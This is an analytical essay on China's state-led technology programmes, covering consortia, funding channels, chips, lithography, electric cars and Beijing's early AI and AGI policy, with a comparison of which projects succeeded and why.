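The science ministry serves as the commission's permanent office. Before the reform, the ministry had 364 official posts and more than 1,000 staff including its affiliated organisations, so the commission probably has much more staff support than other Party commissions. Managing the new-type whole-nation system is the only entirely new job the ministry received in 2023.

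In return, the science ministry gave up a good deal of routine work. The industry ministry took over high-technology parks, and the agriculture ministry took over rural research. Four centres that had helped manage research programmes also left the science ministry, and two of them moved to the National Natural Science Foundation, which funds research. The aim was to separate "athletes from referees", so that the science ministry would plan and supervise research without running the projects itself.

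For each task, officials set a target, usually a finished product, and make one organisation responsible for reaching it. That organisation, most often a state-owned enterprise or a research institute, coordinates the work from the laboratory to the first customer. It can divide up the job, take bids for the parts and sign long-term supply contracts. The state also rewards research institutes in these projects for meeting technical targets and gives less weight to their academic papers.

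### Consortia and laboratories

The organisations that work on a task usually form an innovation consortium. SASAC oversees about two dozen at the national level, in fields such as industrial software, computing networks and advanced materials. Cheung describes three types of consortium, following a group of Chinese researchers.

"High-energy-level" consortia are the elite teams, and they include nearly all the national ones. Central agencies decide that one is needed and put a state-owned enterprise in charge. Carbon fibre and core electronic components each have one. "Deep fusion" consortia connect companies with universities and institutes, mainly to turn research into products. "General" consortia are looser groups that local governments or companies set up for commercial reasons, and China has thousands of them.

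Naughton and colleagues estimated in 2023 that there might be as many as 50 national projects, about twice the number of consortia under SASAC. No official list exists, and the total depends on which consortia one counts, since some local ones also have high-level support. Zhejiang province alone planned to organise 50 between 2023 and 2027. Beijing wants to guide these groups towards national goals without stifling the local and commercial initiative that produced many of them.

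National laboratories are meant to be more permanent than consortia, which can break up when their product is ready. A laboratory keeps its scientists and equipment together for the next problem. The one in Hefei, for instance, specialises in quantum technology. The commission decides where to place the laboratories, and the science ministry is responsible for building them. Laboratories can also join consortia.

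China has also invested heavily in the large facilities that such research often needs. It funded 33 "big science" projects between 1960 and 2010, and Cheung expected the total to reach about 75 by the end of 2025, more than in any other country. He judged only a handful to be world-class.

### How the state chooses a team

In open-bid appointment, a team picks one of the state's published problems, signs a commitment to solve it by a certain date and receives money that it can spend fairly freely. The industry ministry used this method in 2023 for a set of tasks in "future industries". In principle, it lets an unknown team compete with a famous institute. But the government has to know which problems to publish, and some local governments have asked the public to suggest which technologies to treat as urgent bottlenecks. Naughton and colleagues find this almost comic.

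"Horse racing" means paying two or more teams to work on the same problem and dropping the slower ones at a checkpoint. It costs more at first, but it protects the state against choosing the wrong approach. The nuclear ministry lacked the resources to do this in 1960, when it stopped building its plutonium line and relied on enriched uranium. Horse racing makes most sense when nobody knows which approach will work and an extra team costs much less than failure.

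Central agencies still appoint the leaders of the elite consortia, so the state never quite abandoned the 1960s method of "choosing the general and assigning the troops", which Jia Baoyu and two co-authors want to revive. But the agencies now appoint a company, and its partners' engineers go on working for their own employers. The company has to rely on contracts, whereas a chief scientist in 1960 could have staff transferred by order. The older method would be easiest to revive inside the Chinese Academy of Sciences or a single state-owned group. CETC, which supplied four of its own institutes to the gallium nitride project, could already do something like it.

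### Who pays

Details of individual projects are usually secret, so it is easier to trace spending by channel. China's total research spending passed 3.92 trillion yuan ($582 billion) in 2025, or 2.8 percent of GDP, according to Xinhua's *China outlines sci-tech priorities for 2026-2030 to underpin high-quality development* (2026). Companies pay for most of it. The government directly financed 17 percent in 2023, although it also gives large tax deductions for research.

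| Channel | Size | Recent change |
|---|---|---|
| Government science budget | 0.9 percent of GDP in 2025, or roughly 1.3 trillion yuan | Fairly steady as a share of GDP |
| Government guidance funds | Over 13 trillion yuan promised by 2025, about half of it invested | Tighter central rules since 2025 |
| Central bank lending for technology and new equipment | A quota of 1.2 trillion yuan in 2026 | Up from 500 billion in 2024 |
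| Government procurement | 2.5 percent of GDP in 2024 | Down from 4.1 percent in 2016 |
| Procurement by state-owned enterprises | About 38 trillion yuan in 2022 | Flat among the central enterprises |
| Cash subsidies to listed companies outside finance | 182 billion yuan in 2025 | Down from about 240 billion in 2022 |

Most of these figures come from DiPippo and colleagues. They cannot be added together, because some are annual spending and others are commitments built up over many years. Most procurement is also unrelated to new technology.

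The science budget pays for basic research, state laboratories and grants. It also helps pay for megaprojects, very large programmes that each have a defined goal. The government ran 16 under its science plan for 2006 to 2020 and chose another 16 to run until 2030.

A guidance fund works more like an investment company. A government puts in the first money and sets the priorities, then hires professional managers and looks for other investors. The managers use the fund to buy shares in companies, which they hope to sell at a profit. China had fewer than 100 such funds in 2014 and more than 2,100 in 2024. The best known, the national "Big Fund" for semiconductors, is unusually large and was unusually successful at first.

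Many of the others existed largely on paper. DiPippo and colleagues cite a study of 1,849 funds, which found that by 2021 only 26 percent had raised as much as planned. Only about a third had made any investments. The 13 trillion yuan is therefore a poor guide to what companies received.

State banks have much more to lend. The central bank gives them cheap funding for loans to technology companies and for new equipment, at a rate of 1.25 percent by September 2026. The OECD estimates that in 2023 below-market loans were worth more than 2 percent of Chinese companies' revenue, a higher share than in any other region it surveyed. But banks prefer borrowers with factories and a record of repayment. DiPippo and colleagues conclude that credit works best for expanding production or modernising equipment, and poorly for long, uncertain research.

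Procurement rules also favour Chinese products. Standards that the State Council issued in September 2025 give domestic goods a 20 percent price advantage in bids for government contracts. State-owned enterprises have to give newly developed Chinese equipment a fair chance against established products. Manufacturers insure the equipment against failure, and the central government pays most of the premium. This costs the treasury little, but the buyer still bears the loss if the machine is worse than the foreign one it could have bought.

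Such orders have become more attractive as money has grown tighter. The combined government deficit reached 9 percent of GDP in 2025, and local governments have lost much of their income from selling land. Even so, China probably spends a larger share of its economy on industrial policy than any other major country. One estimate put the figure at at least 1.7 percent of GDP in 2019, compared with 0.39 percent in the United States. The International Monetary Fund estimated about 4 percent for 2023, partly because it counted cheap credit and land more generously.

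### Why provinces build the same things

Local officials, who need growth to win promotion, have good reasons to copy each other. A chip factory adds to local growth even if the next province is building the same one. If it fails, the official who approved it may already have moved to another post.

Guidance funds make this worse because their rules generally require local funds to invest at home. A fund in a poor province may have no promising local technology company, so it backs a weak one. Cities have competed to fund the same kinds of semiconductor plants and electric car projects. More than half of local funds also made start-ups promise to buy back their shares if they missed targets for revenue or a stock market listing, which made the investment much like a loan. The typical fund lasted six or seven years, while many companies developing difficult technology need 12 to 15.

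The duplication has had benefits too. Guidance funds gave start-ups easier access to capital and increased the number of patents. Competition between cities can resemble horse racing on a national scale, except that nobody drops the weaker competitors. Cities want to keep open the factories they have invested in, which has led to too much capacity and very low profits in batteries and solar panels.

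Xi acknowledged the problem again on 8 July 2026, telling the country's leading scientists that "wasteful spending and inefficient duplication in investment still persist", according to Xinhua's *Xi calls for advancing Chinese modernization through sci-tech innovation* (2026). The government had already begun to act. In January 2025 it issued guidelines for provinces to merge funds and avoid crowded industries. A year later, four central agencies introduced trial rules that list what funds may and may not invest in, and an annual review that can lead to warning letters or less government money. In March 2026 the State Council also promised a national list of subsidies that local governments may not offer.

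These rules do not change officials' incentives to build the same factories. Economic growth is still the main route to promotion, and the central government has also begun to judge officials on their progress in advanced industries.

### Who judges the result

Engineers can judge a component such as a gallium nitride chip fairly easily by measuring its power and frequency, but the choice of standard still matters. Under the industry ministry's rules, an applicant's product had to be among the best of its kind in China, so a company could qualify with a chip that was worse than a foreign one. Sales are also an unreliable test if the main customers are state-owned enterprises under pressure to buy Chinese products.

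Research is harder to judge. For years Chinese institutions relied on counting papers, titles, degrees and awards, a practice known as the "four onlys" that the government has campaigned against since 2018. It is now testing other ways of evaluating scientists at 123 universities and institutes. In his July speech, Xi called evaluation a "conductor's baton" and said it should reward quality and practical effect.

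The difficulty is greatest when nobody can specify the result in advance. Li Zhe, a researcher at the science ministry's think tank, argues that the new-type whole-nation system is generally unsuited to open-ended basic research and to innovation driven by market competition. The Chinese Academy of Sciences is trying a gentler approach in a programme announced in September 2026, with ten projects on subjects such as dark matter and synthetic cells. The academy will set fewer targets, interfere less and give scientists more room to fail, according to *China steps up frontier science push with new program* (Ma, 2026). This is a sensible way to fund discovery, but it gives up the deadlines and clear goals that made the bomb programme easy to supervise.

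### The known faults and their remedies

The commission was the official remedy for poor coordination. It merged several overlapping bodies. By mid-2024, more than ten provinces had set up their own commissions, many led jointly by the provincial Party secretary and the governor. DiPippo and colleagues find that the system is good at setting priorities but weaker at carrying them out, partly because several agencies may support the same industry with conflicting incentives. Xi's speech suggests that the reform has not solved this, since he was still asking for better coordination of plans, policies and major tasks three years after the commission was founded.

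Scientists have long complained that officials with little scientific knowledge control research money. Cheung describes "considerable resentment" of the science ministry for this reason. The government responded by moving the centres that managed research programmes to the Natural Science Foundation and to ministries with relevant expertise, such as health and agriculture. The separation is incomplete because the science ministry still manages the foundation. The government had also promised in 2018 to stop the ministry running projects, and the fact that it had to repeat the promise suggests that the first attempt failed.

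Corruption has been most visible in the investment funds. In 2022 investigators accused senior managers of the Big Fund of steering billions of yuan to favoured companies and embezzling state money. In another case, Wuhan Hongxin Semiconductor collapsed after officials had put large sums into it, although it was not qualified to make advanced chips. The minister of industry and information technology lost his post at the end of 2024, reportedly over suspected corruption.

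The government has responded with more audits and inspections, and the new fund rules require managers to register their funds and submit to regular reviews. But frightened managers avoid the risky companies the funds are supposed to help. The 2025 guidelines therefore include a "fault-tolerance mechanism", under which reviewers should not judge a fund on one bad investment or year, and managers who have followed the rules can escape liability for losses. Managers still have to trust that an inspector reviewing a failed company several years later will agree that they followed the rules.

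## What state mobilization has delivered since the 1980s, from moon probes to chips

In March 1986 four senior scientists wrote to Deng Xiaoping, China's paramount leader, to warn that the country was falling behind in high technology. All four had worked on the weapons and satellite programmes and later received the 1999 medals. The United States had begun research on defences against nuclear missiles, and Western Europe had answered with a joint technology programme. Deng approved the scientists' proposal within days, and the resulting 863 programme takes its name from the year and month of their letter.

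The government promised the 863 programme about 10 billion yuan over 15 years for seven fields, ranging from biotechnology to lasers, or less than 100 million yuan per field per year. Cheung describes programmes of this period as having "shoestring budgets", because Deng had shifted the country's focus from military to economic development. The 863 programme was meant to keep China in touch with foreign research rather than to build one particular thing, so it had no obvious end point. Its legacy is mostly what grew out of the early work it supported on crewed spaceflight, electric cars and lithography machines for chipmaking. China put an astronaut in orbit in 2003 and became the world's largest maker of electric cars, but its chipmakers still depend on foreign lithography machines.

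The 995 New High Technology Programme, a military effort, received much stronger backing. The leadership launched it after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in May 1999, which Washington called a mistake and Beijing took as a grave threat. According to Cheung, top leaders oversaw the programme directly, and it started work on anti-ship ballistic missiles, hypersonic weapons, anti-satellite weapons and stealth fighters. China shot down one of its own old weather satellites in January 2007, and its first stealth fighter flew four years later. The budget is secret and some of the research began before 1999, so outsiders can't tell how much time the programme saved. Of all the later efforts, it most resembles Two Bombs, One Satellite, because the state was the only customer and wanted the weapons almost regardless of price.

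### Moon probes, satellites and reactors

The government approved a programme of robotic Moon missions in 2004. The first orbiter, Chang'e-1, flew in 2007 and cost about 1.4 billion yuan. A lander followed in 2013, and Chang'e-4 reached the far side in January 2019. Chang'e-5 was due to collect lunar soil in 2017, but its new heavy rocket failed on an earlier flight that July. The mission slipped to the end of 2020, when it returned with 1.7 kilograms. In June 2024 Chang'e-6 brought back samples from the far side, which no other country has done.

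The Jamestown Foundation notes that Xi has credited the new-type whole-nation system with Chang'e-5 as well as Chang'e-4. That gives the doctrine too much credit, since the lunar programme began eleven years before Xi's first known use of the term. The programme is better evidence for the older practice of giving a state industry one clear task and many years to finish it.

Beidou, China's satellite navigation system, took even longer. Work began in 1994, because the armed forces did not want to rely on America's GPS. Beidou covered China by 2000, the Asia-Pacific region by 2012 and the whole world by the summer of 2020, the government's target year. Beijing has published no full account of the cost, which press estimates put at around $10 billion. Beidou also shows how the state can create a civilian market for something it built for itself. The government required many trucks and buses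 to carry Beidou receivers, and manufacturers got enough orders to make the chips cheaply. Phone makers then had little reason to leave Beidou out, because one chip can use several navigation systems at once.

The Hualong One is a nuclear reactor that descends from French designs China bought in the 1980s. Two state-owned companies had developed rival versions, and the government pressed them to merge their designs, although each kept some features of its own. Builders started the first one at Fuqing, on the south-east coast, in May 2015 and connected it to the grid in November 2020, which is very fast for a new reactor design. France began building its own new model at Flamanville in 2007 and did not connect it until December 2024. The Hualong One has done less well abroad. The only ones operating outside China are in Pakistan, a close ally that relied on Chinese loans.

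In all three cases the main customers belonged to the state, and nobody had to persuade them to give up a better foreign product. Other countries had also shown that most of the work was possible. The Soviet Union, for example, used a robotic probe to bring back lunar soil in 1970.

### The airliner and the vaccines

The C919 is a single-aisle airliner that competes with the Airbus A320 and the Boeing 737. The government made a large passenger aircraft one of its 16 megaprojects in 2006, and in 2008 it founded a state-owned company, Comac, to build it. Comac planned to fly the aircraft in 2014 and deliver it in 2016, but it first flew in 2017, and China Eastern, a state-owned airline, received the first one in December 2022. Scott Kennedy of CSIS, a research institute in Washington, estimated in 2020 that Comac had received between $49 billion and $72 billion in state-related support.

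The engines come from CFM, a joint venture between America's GE and France's Safran. Comac had good reason to choose them, because airlines trusted them and China had no comparable engine. But in May 2025 Washington suspended licences to export engines and parts to Comac, restoring them in July after trade talks. Comac later cut its delivery target for that year from 75 aircraft to 25. A Chinese engine is in testing. In 2019 the Chinese Academy of Engineering compared 26 Chinese industries with the world's best. A 2023 update, which Cheung cites, forecast that China's civil aircraft would reach the "advanced ranks" by 2030 but that its aircraft engines would still lag.

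Covid-19 vaccines were a success at first. In early 2020 the government backed five technical approaches at once and let them compete. The oldest approach, which uses killed virus, was the quickest. State-owned Sinopharm won approval for such a vaccine in December 2020, and Sinovac, a private company, followed in February 2021. By the end of 2021 China had given its own people more than 2.5 billion doses and sent over a billion abroad, at a time when rich countries were keeping most of the newer vaccines for themselves.

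The newer mRNA vaccines worked better, especially in older people. Researchers in Hong Kong, which used both kinds, found that two doses of Sinovac's vaccine were about 70 percent effective against severe illness or death in people over 60, compared with almost 90 percent for the German-American BioNTech vaccine. After a third dose, the two were nearly equally effective. The Chinese state had produced an adequate vaccine very quickly, but it never approved the better BioNTech vaccine for general use on the mainland, apparently in the hope of a domestic equivalent. The first Chinese mRNA vaccine won approval in March 2023, three months after the country dropped its Covid controls, by which time most people had caught the virus.

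### The Big Fund

Semiconductors are the hardest test of state mobilization, and the one closest to AI. A chipmaker's customers can often buy from abroad, and its foreign competitors improve every year. It also needs hundreds of specialised suppliers, any one of which can delay the rest.

The state supports chip development mainly through the Big Fund. Lim (2024), in *China is ‘doubling down’ on local chip development*, puts its three rounds at 138.7 billion yuan in 2014, 204.1 billion in 2019 and 344 billion in 2024, or about $96 billion in total. The finance ministry is the largest investor in the third round, alongside state banks and local government investment firms. That round is nearly as large as the $53 billion the American CHIPS Act offered to manufacturers.

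The fund was supposed to help China make 40 percent of the chips it uses by 2020 and 70 percent by 2025, according to DIGITIMES's *China's Big Fund*. China missed the first target. IC Insights, a market research firm, put the share at 15.9 percent in 2020, even counting chips that foreign companies made in China, and forecast 19.4 percent for 2025.

Some of the money was stolen or wasted. The 2022 investigations covered the head of the fund, the chief executive of the company that managed its investments, and Zhao Weiguo, the former chairman of the chip conglomerate Tsinghua Unigroup. Prosecutors indicted the chief executive for bribery in 2024. In May 2025 a court gave Zhao a suspended death sentence for corruption and embezzlement, Caixin Global (2025) reported. Zhao had confessed and returned the money, and could leave prison in as little as 15 years. By the time of the sentence, a government-led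 consortium had taken over Unigroup, after what Bamboo Works' *Zhao Weiguo gets suspended death sentence* calls "huge waste and cost to the state". The foundry Wuhan Hongxin, which local officials had backed, hired one of Taiwan's best-known chip engineers and spent three years on construction, but closed in June 2021 without having sold a chip.

Yet Unigroup had also helped to found YMTC, now China's largest maker of flash memory and one of the Big Fund's best investments. Venture investors expect most bets to fail and a few to cover the losses, and by that standard the corruption does not make the whole fund a failure. A stronger criticism is that officials could not tell successful companies like YMTC from failed ones like Wuhan Hongxin until the money was gone.

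### What SMIC and Huawei can make

Chipmakers name each generation of chips after a length in nanometres, with smaller numbers for newer generations. In August 2023 Huawei released a phone with a 7-nanometre processor made by SMIC. American officials had thought export controls would prevent this. Taiwan's TSMC, the world's leading contract chipmaker, had begun producing 7-nanometre chips in 2018, so SMIC was about five years behind.

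SMIC has since advanced a little. A newer Huawei phone chip, the Kirin 9030, was China's most advanced to date when TechInsights analysts took it apart in late 2025, according to Bloomberg's *China’s Huawei, SMIC Make Progress With Chips, Report Finds* (2025). But TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026) argues that the new process is unsuitable for data-centre chips, because these are much larger than phone chips, so each is likelier to contain a defect and too few would work. TSMC, meanwhile, is making 2-nanometre chips. Bloomberg (2026) reported in May that Huawei is experimenting with an unusual technical route to narrow the gap.

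Chinese chipmakers are nevertheless doing well. SMIC's revenue reached a record $3.19 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and its profit more than doubled from a year earlier, according to Ma (2026), in *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates*. Chinese customers supplied 91 percent of the revenue. Zhang (2026), in *Several Chinese chipmakers post upbeat Q3 earnings*, puts the memory maker CXMT's revenue at 118.7 billion yuan ($17.8 billion), seven times as much as a year earlier. Both articles appeared in the state-run Global Times, which presents the results as a victory for self-reliance, but CXMT's chief executive also credited a worldwide memory shortage that had pushed up prices. The Big Fund has a direct interest in SMIC's results because it became the company's third-largest shareholder in June, according to Cao (2026), in *China’s Big Fund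 becomes SMIC’s third-largest shareholder after record buyout*.

### Twenty years of trying to print circuits

SMIC cannot easily get past 7 nanometres because of its lithography machines, which project a pattern onto a silicon wafer coated with a light-sensitive chemical. Most of them use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light. The best DUV machines are immersion machines, which hold water above the wafer to sharpen the image. A chipmaker can reach 7 nanometres with one by exposing the same layer of the chip several times, but this is slow and spoils more chips. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light draws finer lines because its wavelength is about fourteen times shorter. Only the Dutch company ASML sells EUV machines, and it has never sold one to a customer in China.

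*A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*, from the American forecasting group AI Futures Project, describes China's failed first attempts to build DUV lithography machines. In 2002 the 863 programme assigned the work to a new company, Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE), which fell well short. The government tried again with a megaproject in 2008, and in 2011 SMEE produced a prototype for 90-nanometre chips, a generation that the leading chipmakers had reached about eight years earlier. That machine has never sold, though SMEE did find customers for simpler machines that package finished chips.

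A Chinese chip executive told the Financial Times in 2023 that academics, not industrial engineers, had checked the domestic machines, and that no chipmaker had "dared" to switch one on in its factory. Qian (2024) makes a similar but more general complaint in *China's Technological Advancements and Innovation in 2023*, that institutes, companies and universities follow their own agendas. But the chipmakers were being sensible, because an ASML machine made more good chips per hour and they could still buy one. China imported about 180 DUV machines between 2021 and 2024.

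Lithography machines improve mainly through use, and SMEE had state funding but no customer as closely involved as ASML's were. ASML's engineers worked beside TSMC's for years, fixing faults that appeared only after thousands of wafers. TSMC, Intel and Samsung also invested in ASML to keep its EUV work going.

Export controls began to supply one. China now mass-produces machines for etching, cleaning and coating wafers, which Tom's Hardware's *China's EUV technology 'at a similar stage to ASML in 2004'* describes as world-class. Lithography has progressed much more slowly. Potkin's Reuters report, *China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools*, says that Aishengna, a state-owned company in Shanghai, began producing immersion DUV machines in July 2026. Aishengna had absorbed teams from SMEE and from Yuliangsheng, a younger firm with links to Huawei. It planned to make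 about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027, with the first going to the chipmakers SMIC, CXMT and Hua Hong. James (2026), in *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*, compares the five with ASML's 130 a year. Potkin's source said the machine needed more testing and was still far from matching ASML's.

### The Shenzhen prototype

The EUV effort is the closest thing China now has to the old bomb programme. Reuters' *Inside China’s ‘Manhattan Project’ to rival Western chip power* (2025) reported that a team in a guarded laboratory in Shenzhen had completed a prototype EUV machine early that year. Its sources are anonymous people with knowledge of the project, two of whom compared it to the American bomb programme. The Chinese government runs the project as part of a chip strategy under Ding Xuexiang, the head of the Central Science and Technology Commission. Huawei, a private company, coordinates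 a network of firms and state institutes with thousands of engineers, and its founder, Ren Zhengfei, briefs senior leaders.

Many details of the chip effort resemble the 1960s. Recruits use false names and false identity cards. Huawei staff on chip teams often sleep at work and may not go home during the week. The builders learn by taking foreign machines apart, as the early missile engineers did with Soviet R-2s. They salvage components from old ASML equipment and buy others second-hand through intermediaries. About 100 recent graduates work solely on dismantling and reassembling parts. Each has a camera over the desk and earns a bonus for successfully reassembling a part.

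The essential people again learned their trade abroad. The team includes recently retired, Chinese-born ASML engineers, and the sources said the work would have been nearly impossible without them. This time the state has to pay to recruit them, and a drive that began in 2019 offered signing bonuses of 3 to 5 million yuan ($420,000 to $700,000) and help with buying a home. One institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences advertised "uncapped" salaries for lithography researchers with doctorates.

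Inside an EUV machine, a laser hits droplets of molten tin 50,000 times a second, turning them into plasma that gives off EUV light. Mirrors guide the light to the wafer. The Shenzhen machine produces the light, but by December 2025 it had not made a working chip. It is crude and fills most of a factory floor, while ASML's is about the size of a school bus. The hardest parts to replace are the mirrors, which take months to make and which ASML gets from the German firm Zeiss. The government wanted working chips by 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 more realistic.

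### Where the effort stands in late 2026

In August 2026 James still described an "EUV prototype with no chips". The main news since then is that Langdao Silex, a start-up with roots in a Tsinghua University laboratory, showed an EUV light source in October. Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source* reports that it has a little over 15 watts of power and that, according to the company, 90 percent of its components are domestic. The company expects to need three to five years to commercialise it. ASML's first machines for volume production had about 250 watts, and a light source is only one part of a machine.

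South Korean specialists suspected political motives for publicizing the prototype. Ahn Jin-ho of Hanyang University said in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) that China may want to persuade Washington that its export controls are pointless. Kim Hyung-joon of Seoul National University pointed to pressure on state-backed projects to show results and attract more money. The claims about the prototype may still be true, but these motives are reasons to wait until it produces chips before accepting them.

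Forecasts of when China will have a commercially useful machine differ by more than a decade.

| Forecaster | Immersion DUV | EUV |
|---|---|---|
| People close to the project, 2025 | | Working chips from the prototype by 2030 |
| Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis, March 2026 | Fully Chinese machines by 2030 | "Pre-commercial" machines by 2030 |
| UBS, September 2026 | High-volume production in two to five years | Nothing viable within a decade |
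| AI Futures Project, 2026 | Large-scale use for 7-nanometre chips between 2032 and 2038 | Large-scale use for 5-nanometre chips between 2037 and 2044 |

Much of the disagreement is about whether success means a working prototype or commercial production. ASML had a working EUV prototype in 2001 but, by its own account, EUV produced no commercial chips until 2019. A Chinese prototype could therefore print a few chips in 2030 without contradicting any of the pessimistic forecasts in the table.

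UBS reached its view by comparing Chinese patents on lasers and light sources with ASML's, and found the Chinese patents at about the level of 2004, according to TNW's *UBS says China is unlikely to match ASML’s top tool this decade*. Patents are a doubtful guide to a secret project. The AI Futures Project based its estimate on ASML's history, judging the Shenzhen prototype roughly equal to ASML's demonstration machines of 2006 to 2008. TSMC began making 5-nanometre chips with EUV 12 to 14 years later, in 2020, and the same interval would put Chinese production at 2037 to 2039. A second calculation, which starts from when each side began serious work, gives 2038 to 2044.

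One company's history is weak evidence, as the AI Futures Project recognises. China could go faster than ASML did because it already knows to use tin, which ASML settled on only after trying xenon. It can also hire ASML's former staff, steal documents and use AI research tools that ASML lacked. But ASML could rely on suppliers such as Zeiss that already led the world, while Chinese firms make less than 1 percent of even the light-sensitive chemicals that DUV machines need. The late 2030s seem a reasonable central guess for commercial EUV in China. A surprise is more likely to be early than late, because the project has people, money and proof from abroad that EUV works, and AI tools keep improving.

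Beijing seems to think the work needs more concentration. In September 2026 it published a five-year plan for electronics that puts "full-chain breakthroughs in integrated circuits" first, according to Global Times' *China prioritizes full-chain semiconductor push in new five-year plan* (2026). Earlier, a group of leading chip executives and academics had called creating a Chinese ASML an urgent matter for the whole nation. For 2030 they proposed a more modest goal than EUV: secure production at 28 nanometres, stable production at 14 and a trial line at 7, all with Chinese equipment.

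### From 35 chokepoints to 14

The closest thing to an overall measure of progress comes from the press. The 2018 newspaper list of 35 chokepoint technologies included lithography machines, heavy-duty gas turbines, aircraft design software and high-strength stainless steel. Cheung reports that a June 2023 review by Chinese media organisations found only 14 of the 35 were still chokepoints. That would mean China had solved 21, or 60 percent, in five years.

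Such a count deserves little weight. Journalists chose the 35 items, so the list was never a complete inventory of what China lacked. The count treats every item equally, although lacking a certain grade of stainless steel is a much smaller problem than lacking lithography. The list also stays fixed as technology changes, and it omits high-bandwidth memory, a component of AI chips that Washington restricted in December 2024.

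The biggest weakness is that "solved" can describe a laboratory sample, a prototype or a product that factories buy. Ahn remembers the excitement a few years ago over a Chinese DUV machine that, as far as he knows, no factory ever used in mass production. In December 2023 a shareholder in SMEE announced online that the company had built a machine for 28-nanometre chips, and the post soon disappeared. A stricter test would be whether Chinese factories could keep running if imports stopped tomorrow, and at what cost.

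The Academy of Engineering's comparison is more useful because it covers whole industries and includes the ones where China is behind. In 2019 it found that China trailed the leaders in 15 of 26 industries, with the widest gaps in five: chips, aircraft engines, agricultural machinery, operating systems and industrial software, and the core electronics of automated factories. The 2023 update projected that all five would still lag in 2030. The assessors are Chinese engineers with some interest in keeping research budgets high, so they may overstate the gaps. But China has clearly made less progress on the hardest problems than the fall from 35 to 14 suggests.

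### Electric cars and batteries

Electric vehicles, China's greatest commercial success in technology, owe little to the whole-nation method. The 863 programme put 880 million yuan into electric vehicle research from 2001, but this did not create an industry. Growth came after 2009, when the government began to subsidise purchases. Kennedy estimates that state support for electric vehicles, including tax relief, charging stations and government orders, totalled about $231 billion between 2009 and 2023, more than twice what the Big Fund has raised.

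The state tied electric-car subsidies to sales rather than giving them to one chosen team, and hundreds of companies competed for them. Some faked their sales figures to collect subsidies, and many went bankrupt. Cities supported local favourites. Hefei, which also backed CXMT, rescued the carmaker NIO in 2020. The state protected battery makers such as CATL for several years by denying subsidies to cars with South Korean batteries. It then exposed Chinese carmakers to foreign competition by letting Tesla build its own factory in Shanghai, which opened in 2019 and forced them to improve. By 2023 Qian could describe BYD, a private company that started with phone batteries, as a global market leader. About half the new cars sold in China in 2025 were electric or plug-in hybrids.

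China's electric car industry is strong evidence that the state can help to build a leading industry, but weak evidence that it should do so by command. Nobody gave one organisation the task of building the Chinese electric car, and drivers, rather than a commission, determined the winning battery chemistry by comparing price and range. Defenders of the new-type system could fairly reply that its official definition includes markets and domestic demand. But if the definition covers any industry with subsidies and customers, it is too broad to predict which industries will succeed.

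### What separates the successes from the failures

| Case | Main customers | Foreign competition | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chang'e | The state | None for the contract | Reached its goals, one mission three years late |
| Beidou | The armed forces, then vehicle and phone makers | GPS, which users can combine with it | Global service on time |
| Hualong One | State power companies | Little at home | Quick to build, exported only to Pakistan |
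| C919 | Mostly state airlines | Airbus and Boeing | In service six years late, with foreign engines |
| Covid-19 vaccines | The state | Kept out at home | Very fast, then slow to adopt mRNA |
| Lithography | Chipmakers | ASML | No DUV machine in volume use after 24 years; an EUV prototype |
| Electric cars | Millions of drivers | Strong, including Tesla in Shanghai | World leader, at great expense |

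A state customer helps but isn't enough. China's big state-owned airlines ordered the C919 in large numbers, but Comac still could not build it on time or without foreign engines. Electric cars show that a project can also succeed in a free market. The state has done best where it could specify exactly what it wanted and then accept whatever met the specification. A Moon probe has to work only once, whereas a lithography machine has to run all day for years and print chips that can compete with those from a machine that ASML has improved in the meantime.

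Experience also matters. Engineers had been building rockets and reactors for the state since the 1950s, while SMEE began with almost nothing. The known cases make the state's record look better than it is, because failures in secret military programmes are not disclosed.

### What would have happened without the state

Without state programmes, China would have no Moon probes and no Beidou, since no private buyer would have paid for them. It would probably have as many nuclear reactors, but of French, American or Russian design. Its airlines would fly mostly foreign aircraft, as they do now.

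The state's contribution is harder to judge in chips. SMIC opened in 2000 with foreign and Shanghai money, 14 years before the Big Fund, and would very likely exist in some form without it. YMTC and CXMT probably would not, because new memory makers lose money for years before they can compete with Samsung. But American controls caused much of the recent growth. Linghao Bao, an analyst at the research firm Trivium China, told Lim that the controls had made Chinese companies "more willing to seek domestic alternatives".

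Lithography supports Bao's point, because China began producing immersion machines only after the controls had restricted foreign ones. More money and Huawei's engineers arrived in the same years, so the controls were not the only cause. But they gave Chinese toolmakers a customer who needed the machine to work, which the state had not managed to provide in twenty years.

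## What Beijing has said and done about AI and AGI

The Shenzhen lithography project has a target year, a coordinating company and a member of the Politburo Standing Committee overseeing it. As of early December 2026, no comparable Chinese project to build AGI was publicly known. But Xi has called for the new-type whole-nation system to serve AI, and the current five-year plan includes research on a technology whose Chinese name can be, but need not be, translated as "AGI". The public record suggests that the leadership wants very good AI that does not depend on other countries, but has not ordered anyone to build AGI.

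### The 2017 plan and its megaproject

Xi spoke about AI as early as June 2014, when he told the members of China's two national academies to assess the new technologies and plan for them, according to China Daily's *China steps up AI growth, governance* (2026). In July 2017 the State Council issued an AI plan, whose best-known goal was to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. The plan also aimed for a core AI industry worth 1 trillion yuan by that year. The industry ministry valued the core industry at over 1.2 trillion yuan ($177 billion) already in 2025, with more than 6,200 companies, though officials have some freedom in deciding what counts as "core".

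The 2017 plan uses the term for AGI, *tongyong rengong zhineng*, but only in a single topic on "data-driven" mathematical models and theory, within a long list of basic research. Matthew Johnson quotes the phrase in the Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy*, the fullest argument that Beijing is pursuing AGI. He takes it as evidence that AGI was a core research target from the start, but he also writes that policy in 2017 and 2018 did not use the term by name, which his own quotation contradicts. Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) also overlooks the phrase and calls the 2026 plan the first important national policy document to mention AGI.

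The state made AI one of the megaprojects due to run until 2030, but spent only about $300 million on it, spread over dozens of small research projects. DeepSeek raised about fifty times as much in its second funding round. The $300 million figure comes from a debate between an imaginary "Believer" and "Skeptic" on whether China was racing to AGI, published in early 2025 by ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology. The Skeptic adds that officials in those years cared mostly about facial recognition, surveillance, self-driving cars and factory automation.

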